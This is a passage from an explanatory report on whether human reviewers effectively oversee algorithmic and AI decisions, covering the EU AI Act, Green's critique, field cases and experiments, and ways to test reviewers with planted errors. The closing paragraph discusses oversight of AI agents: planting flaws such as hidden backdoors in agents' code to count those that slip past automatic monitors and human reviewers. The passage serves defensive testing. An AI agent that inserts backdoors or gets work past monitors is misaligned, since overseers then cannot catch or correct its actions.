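- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This definition can exclude nominal review, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining review works. A doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, could not meet the second condition. The discriminatory AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment still influenced the choices of human resources and banking professionals, even though they could probably have met all three conditions.

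In a briefing that does not offer legal interpretation, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Testing whether oversight meets this definition requires comparing decisions made with and without the reviewer, not just describing the reviewer's job.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring, credit, welfare, education and policing tools. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system where appropriate. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,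 training, authority and support.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, if EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate, it can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do especially serious harm.

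None of these requirements applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

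The same amendment weakened a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. The Joint Research Centre warned professionals about their discriminatory AI, but the AI still influenced them.

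In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the provision on different grounds, arguing that its focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Polish job centres illustrate the problem of context. The software's supplier could have warned advisers about automation bias, but could not have given them more time or made their supervisors more tolerant of overrides.

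Compliance with a requirement for effective human oversight is also hard to check with traditional tests, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. A regulator can inspect a stop button and a training certificate, but neither shows whether the overseer would notice a wrong output. A test with planted errors would be more informative.

### Parliament's doubts about mere presence

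The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the software. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

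The evidence strongly supports the finding about presence, but the demand for independence is more difficult. The Swedish breast screening trial was designed so that the software's score would influence radiologists. Software that never influences reviewers doesn't help them. The committee's standard makes most sense if it requires reviewers to be able to reject the software's answer for good reasons, without requiring them to ignore it.

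The finding does not change the law. The committee made 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

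Green's criticism goes further than the committee's. He examined 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or existing laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk tools. The documents take three approaches, and he objects to all three.

| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
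| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | An organisation can escape the rule by adding a nominal reviewer |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People tend to override software in ways that make decisions worse |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State requires meaningful review of important decisions that use facial recognition | The documents give no precise standard, and the conditions they suggest do not reliably help |

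His first objection is right about the literal wording, but SCHUFA and the Uber ruling show that European courts now look beyond that wording. He also points out that restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many controversial systems, because a person already makes the final decision in most child protection cases and criminal courts.

The second objection is the most important. Green bases it partly on Bainbridge's point that people struggle to check a machine that outperforms them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of psychological research, gives the example of a diagnostic system that is right for 90% of patients, overseen by doctors who are right for 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or no and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, doctor and software will disagree in 26 of 100 cases. The software will be right in 18 of those, so a doctor who always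 follows his or her own opinion will make the results worse.

A doctor who knows something the software doesn't may still pick out some of the other eight, as Allegheny's hotline staff caught some of the faulty scores. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can therefore still be useful, if they know when to trust it. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but gives more weight to laboratory experiments and to evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release people.

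Green identifies three usual conditions for "meaningful" involvement: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it, and considers all the relevant information. He argues that many reviewers can already disagree but don't use that ability well, and that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. The redesigned display for checking AI agents had that effect. But withholding reasons also does harm, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed.

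### What the field evidence changes

Green's first claim is that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm. Professionals in the Colorado child protection trial and the Swedish screening trial got better results with software, but neither trial had a group in which the software decided alone. Studies that compare people's decisions with the software's own are therefore better evidence on this claim. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than their bail tool, and Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than an automatic check did. But Danish recruiters narrowed their AI's gender gap, and whether the Wisconsin judge beat the tool depends on how bad needless cash bail is.

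These results support the claim that lawmakers should not assume a reviewer will catch errors simply because the law requires one, and that is enough to support much of Green's criticism of current policy. The results are too mixed to support a general claim that people cannot do the review these laws require.

The Colorado trial is a stronger challenge to another part of Green's argument, that an agency should change or stop using an algorithm that leaves out something essential to a decision. Colorado's score left out the report that had just come in, which is a very serious omission. Yet the trial suggests that children suffered less harm when teams could see the score, so software that is unfit to make a decision can still help a person make it.

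### Can a promise of oversight excuse bad software?

Green's second claim is that human oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court required warnings with the score and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

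Green is right that the court relied on judges to correct a tool without evidence that they could. Green also sees a contradiction, because if the score cannot change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion may not protect the defendant from its errors. That overstates the conflict, since a score could properly influence a close case without deciding every case.

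Human oversight can also shift blame onto the staff who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the human investigation. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Such a system might still produce useful leads, but only if detectives rule out the 24 wrong matches in every 25. Green argues that the people who chose the system bear more responsibility than the staff who used it. Elish makes a similar argument with the concept of the "moral crumple zone".

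These cases show that officials cite human oversight to defend their systems, but not how often the promise of oversight leads an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. Agencies can also adopt damaging systems without that promise, as Michigan and Australia did when they required no one to examine each case.

Research on trust makes Green's explanation more plausible. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human takes part. They may expect that person to catch mistakes, understand unusual circumstances, and explain or change the result, and they may assume someone will be accountable. A doctor who cannot explain the software's diagnosis or has no authority to change it may therefore reassure patients without giving them what they expect.

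A human reviewer does not remove all distrust, though. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice labelled with different sources. People considered the advice less reliable when they thought AI had helped to write it, even alongside a doctor, than when they thought a doctor had written it alone.

Most of this research measures people's willingness to trust or use AI, not whether agencies approve worse systems. It is good evidence that oversight can reassure people without improving decisions, but only indirect evidence for Green's wider claim. The reassurance is commercially useful, and one stated aim of the AI Act is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. People can reasonably feel more confident if human review improves the results, but they need evidence that it does.

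### Proving that oversight works before adoption

Green proposes that agencies provide this evidence in advance. An agency would first have to justify in writing why the decision needs an algorithm, and show that the algorithm improves staff decisions and that any human oversight works. It would then publish the justification and could not use the system until after public review and approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make a system acceptable if it violated fundamental rights.

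The evidence can take a lot of work to collect. To measure a catch rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an agency needs to see how reviewers respond to about 92 wrong outputs. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, finding that many means establishing the right answer for about 4,600 ordinary cases. Planting 92 errors in practice files would be much quicker, although people may be more alert in a test than in their ordinary work.

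A test before adoption also cannot show exactly what will happen afterwards, because software changes, staff leave and workloads increase. The two Colorado counties used versions of the same scoring tool, but their studies gave very different impressions of its value. An agency could get approval for a limited trial, compare cases with and without the tool, and repeat the test after major changes. Small agencies would probably have to share results, because few towns handle thousands of similar cases a year.

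These costs are a reason to require less proof for systems that do little harm. But when a system can take away a family's income, they are a poor excuse for adopting it without knowing whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Public approval can show whether a community wants the system at all, which accuracy figures cannot. Voters can still approve a faulty system, so approval cannot replace testing.

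### Reasons for human judgment that do not rest on accuracy

Besides accuracy, another reason to involve a person is individual justice, the idea that each person deserves a decision on the merits of their own case rather than one based on how similar people behaved. Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, argues that this requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. The students who protested against England's calculated grades had this kind of complaint, and it would have been valid even if the formula was right on average.

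A second reason is dignity. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. A claimant may want someone to hear her explanation and recognise how the decision will affect her, even if the result stays the same. She may also want someone she can ask for reasons, who has to answer for them.

These are good reasons for human judgment, but a human decision does not automatically provide these benefits. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells an experience of the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on the waiting list for an overbooked flight. Passengers could speak to staff, but the staff could only apply the procedure. They gave the two remaining seats to the first two people on the list without considering anyone's circumstances.

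People generalise from other cases too, as the weaker bail judges did with out-of-state addresses. The reasons people give may also be less informative than they seem, as with the analysts who repeated an AI agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq concludes that neither accuracy nor people's interest in participating and being given reasons justifies a general right to a human decision. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. Calibration means that predicted risks match outcomes, so that about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk of missing court do miss it. Green also accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

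Huq's objection is convincing where a human decision would be just as impersonal and less accurate. It is weaker where the affected person knows something the system cannot record. A fraud model could be perfectly calibrated across thousands of Uber drivers and still have no information about the closed road that forced one of them to detour. That driver needs someone who will listen and can change the decision, though a driver who only wants a correctly calculated payment may not.

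## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Several of the nine settings cover more than one case. For those, the row describes the case named in brackets.

| Setting | Human's role | Information beyond the system's | Time per case | Power to change the result | Feedback on past decisions | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection (Colorado trial) | Team decides whom to investigate | The new report | About 20 minutes | Full | Not reported | Less harm to children than without the score | Moderate: one trial, just significant |
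| Bail (mid-Atlantic city) | Judge decides on release | A few facts in a short report | A few minutes | Full | Apparently little | About 90% of judges did worse than the tool | Strong for quick decisions |
| Hiring (Danish job portal) | Recruiter picks candidates | Own search of the database | Not reported | Full | None on who got the job | AI's gender gap roughly halved | Moderate: no random assignment |
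| Breast screening (Swedish trial) | Radiologist reads every scan | Little: the same image | Perhaps half a minute | Full | Not reported | 29% more cancers found, 44% fewer readings | Strong on detection, unsettled on overdiagnosis |
| Welfare (Polish job centres) | Adviser confirms or changes a category | The interview | About 5 minutes | Formal: each change needed a justification | Not reported | 0.58% of categories changed | Strong on how rarely, none on accuracy |
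| Company sign-off (Cigna) | Doctor signs refusals | The patient's file, if opened | 1.2 seconds | Full on paper | Not reported | Unknown | Strong that review was nominal |
| Driverless cars (Tempe test car) | Driver watches and takes over | Own view of the road | 2–4 seconds to react | Full | Supervisors rarely checked | One fatal crash, no catch rate | Strong on one crash only |
| Schools (AI-text detectors) | Lecturer judges flags | Drafts or a talk with the student, if sought | Varies | Yes, through a misconduct process | Little | Unknown | Weak |
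| AI agents (coding experiment) | User checks the agent's code | Can run the code | 6–11 minutes | Full | Given once, halfway | 39% of hidden defects fixed | Moderate: small experiment |

### Which conditions go with useful review

Review looks useful in Colorado, Denmark and Sweden, and nominal in Poland and at Cigna. The difference seems to depend on whether reviewers examined something that could show the system to be wrong, rather than on their formal power, which they had in every case. Colorado's teams had information from the phone call, and Danish recruiters could search for people the AI had left out. Cigna's doctors had no time to open the files. Polish advisers had the person in front of them, but disagreeing with the system meant extra work.

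Review time alone is a poor predictor of how well oversight works. Half a minute can be enough for a mammogram, but five minutes were too few for an interview with 24 questions.

Combining people and software can also work when the people have little information that the software lacks, as it did with the Swedish radiologists, perhaps because people and software misread different images. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* supports that explanation. It reports that across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI models did better than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and models made different errors.

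Other exceptions had good conditions for oversight but poor results. Michigan's investigators could contact claimants but applied a faulty rule. Safety staff in Baltimore County correctly cancelled a gun alert within two minutes, but a principal restarted it. Douglas County's teams worked much like those in the successful Colorado trial, but the score rarely changed their minds.

The table also omits motive. The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Reviewers' intentions could explain several failures. The EDPS reports that Australian staff, working under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, passed many Robodebt notices without proper review. The bankers and recruiters who put their employer's interests before fairness had a similar reason to let errors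 through.

These nine settings are not a random sample. Journalists, courts and inquiries mostly examine cases where something has gone wrong, so scandals are over-represented, while routine successes, such as a benefits clerk correcting errors for twenty years, go unrecorded. Trials create a bias in the other direction, because an agency that invites researchers to run one is probably better managed than most. With nine rows and at least as many possible explanations, the table can suggest which conditions matter but can't prove it.

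### What happens on average in experiments

Experiments are less likely than real-world cases to come to attention because of a scandal. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

People and automated systems working together outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium-to-large difference, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% range 0.07 to 0.39).

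The right comparison depends on the choice an organisation faces. A child protection agency that is not allowed to let software decide needs to know whether the software helps its staff, and on average it does. An office that already automates a decision and is considering adding a reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer would improve on the software. The better-of-the-two standard is also slightly harsh, because the better one is identified from the results, and an office has to choose before it has them.

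The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One team of researchers used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
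| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is consistent with the bail cases, where most judges did worse than their tool. It also poses a problem for oversight, because as software improves, it outperforms people at more tasks.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options, as most reviewers do. They gained 0.19 when people created something such as text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance.

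*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Almost none of the 420 papers were in the earlier analysis, but the pattern is the same. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. Newer models have therefore not removed this shortfall, at least in these experiments. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which only three of the experiments in the older analysis had tried. This is a correlation between studies, so the better results may have other causes.

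The experiments may also understate how well people can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant judged 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants received such feedback in only 10 of the papers.

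When participants got both explanations and feedback, people and the system together did 0.3 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, though the range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the gap may have other causes. But the feedback column in the table suggests that many workplaces resemble the condition without feedback.

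### More use, less accuracy

One experiment shows that human involvement can make a system more popular but its results worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly in their twenties, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each pupil and chose to get a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. They knew the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

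Participants who could not adjust the recommendation chose the model 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised that by 7 percentage points. People with that option changed 63% of the recommendations and felt more confident in the result, although their average error was slightly higher, at 18.0 percentile points instead of 17.4.

The participants were also slightly less likely to change the worst recommendations than the others (60% against 64%), and changed them by less. This may not have been carelessness, because they knew only what the model knew. The worst predictions were usually for pupils who had done surprisingly well or badly for their profile, which nothing on the screen could have revealed. As with the bail judges, reviewers with no extra information had little chance of finding the large errors.

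The experiment gives some support to Green's worry that a promise of oversight helps sell faulty systems. But it measured how individuals chose a source of advice, and an agency buying software may behave differently.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI was right about two defendants and wrong about the third. Half the participants gave their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and half gave it afterwards.

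On the case the AI got wrong, 66% of participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were correct, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. Most of that advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own. At that step, 43% of them were correct, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be chance. Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict at that step, and another 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which did not count as correct.

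But judging first lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Of those who saw its answer first, 63% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not seen it.

The method does not work everywhere either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which three measures meant to make people think before accepting advice failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. An office that wants the benefit of independent judgment probably needs to record each person's first answer and stop that person from discarding it unnoticed.

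### A second reviewer

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of doing that. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The study simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgments of fake videos.

The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The simulation suggests that an organisation should save its most experienced staff for those cases, because the weakest third of first reviewers gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the best third.

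However, the method is worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Accuracy was about 10 points higher than with ordinary advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points lower when it was wrong. People who get advice tend to stick to their own answer, which protects them when the advice is bad. An independent tie-breaker, however, often makes the same mistake as the AI.

The AI was right in 77% of cases, so in every 100 cases the method stops people from overturning about eight right answers but lets through about three more of the AI's errors. It does more good than harm unless an uncaught error is more than about three times as bad as an overturned right answer, which may well be true in breast screening or child protection.

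Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight also depends on staff informally consulting colleagues, and that a confident-looking score may discourage them from doing so. This is plausible, especially given how Colorado's teams worked, but Banks offers no measurements of it.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 pooled analysis. In the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, so the evidence is now somewhat more favorable. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A link to the right line of a payslip meets that condition, but a paragraph on how the model weighs income probably doesn't.

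A poor explanation of a system's recommendation can make people's decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. Their choices were significantly less accurate when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation.

Confidence scores also made no difference on average in 2024, but their quality may matter more than their presence. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people received advice from AIs, four of which were right 66% of the time. The AIs differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People were right 67% of the time with the AI whose confidence was least informative and 78% with the most informative of those four, well above what the people or the AI managed alone. Each group had only about 22 people, but a buyer could reasonably ask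 a supplier how often the system is wrong when its stated confidence is high.

### Training, practice and caseload

Training against automation bias has a poor record, even among experts, according to a 2010 review cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). Feedback on real mistakes looks more promising, since the programmers in the coding experiment fixed more hidden defects after seeing their results.

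Practice maintains skill rather than vigilance. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active, and take an operating test every year. Gan and Gan suggest a similar minimum of unaided checking for people who review software. They also use a mathematical model to show why an employer can have an incentive to neglect this practice. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a better automatic checker raises detection from 87% to 99% while it works. The organisation then stops paying for practice, and its staff detect 22% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75% at an organisation with the weaker checker.

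None of the studies from the nine settings tested a limit on caseload, although reviewers often complain of overwork. The closest evidence is that Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

An office can at least calculate how many cases its reviewers can check properly. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer with six free hours can do 36 a day. If 200 cases arrive each day, the office has to choose which 36 to check or hire more people, because one person asked to approve all 200 can review them only nominally.

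### How an organisation can test its own reviewers

Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. An office that handles benefit claims could proceed like this:

1. Take 50 closed claims for which the right answer is certain, and replace the system's output with a wrong one.
2. Mix them with 950 ordinary claims so that nothing marks them out. Stop every planted claim before it can affect a real person.
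3. Count how many of the 50 the reviewers correct.
4. Ask someone independent to re-examine every ordinary claim the reviewers changed.

The planted errors need checking too. *EduPanel* altered 34 of its AI's ratings and then had to discard eight because they were not clearly wrong. The study also shows why the office should count corrections rather than disagreements. The experts disagreed with many of the planted errors, but they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error, hardly more often than after a correct output (17%).

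Suppose the reviewers correct 20 of the 50. Their catch rate is 40%, but another 50 errors might have given a different result. The 95% range runs from roughly 28% to 54%. More planted errors narrow it, though slowly:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 22–61% |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 28–54% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 31–50% |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 33–47% |

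Fifty errors are therefore enough to show that a team misses many, but too few to rank its members. If ten reviewers share them, each sees five. Someone who catches one of five could have a true catch rate from 4% to 62%, so a manager who disciplined that person may be punishing them for bad luck.

A catch rate of 40% also doesn't show that review helps, because reviewers may change correct decisions to wrong ones. Suppose they changed 46 of the ordinary claims, and the independent check finds that 19 changes were right and 27 were wrong. Review then added a net eight errors to those claims. A split of 19 to 27 could easily be due to chance, so the office should collect more cases before it abolishes the role. But it has no grounds for telling claimants that review protects them.

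A test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error planted. If all 50 are miscounted wages, the test doesn't show whether reviewers would question an unlawful averaging rule. Gan and Gan recommend testing people with and without the software, which shows whether they could cope if it failed and whether they are deferring to it.

For AI agents, a test of human oversight has to cover more than the finished work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, throughout the agents' activity and counting those that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. It also proposes timing each stage from the agent's action to the repair, because a reviewer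 who finds a backdoor after a month may be too late to prevent the damage.
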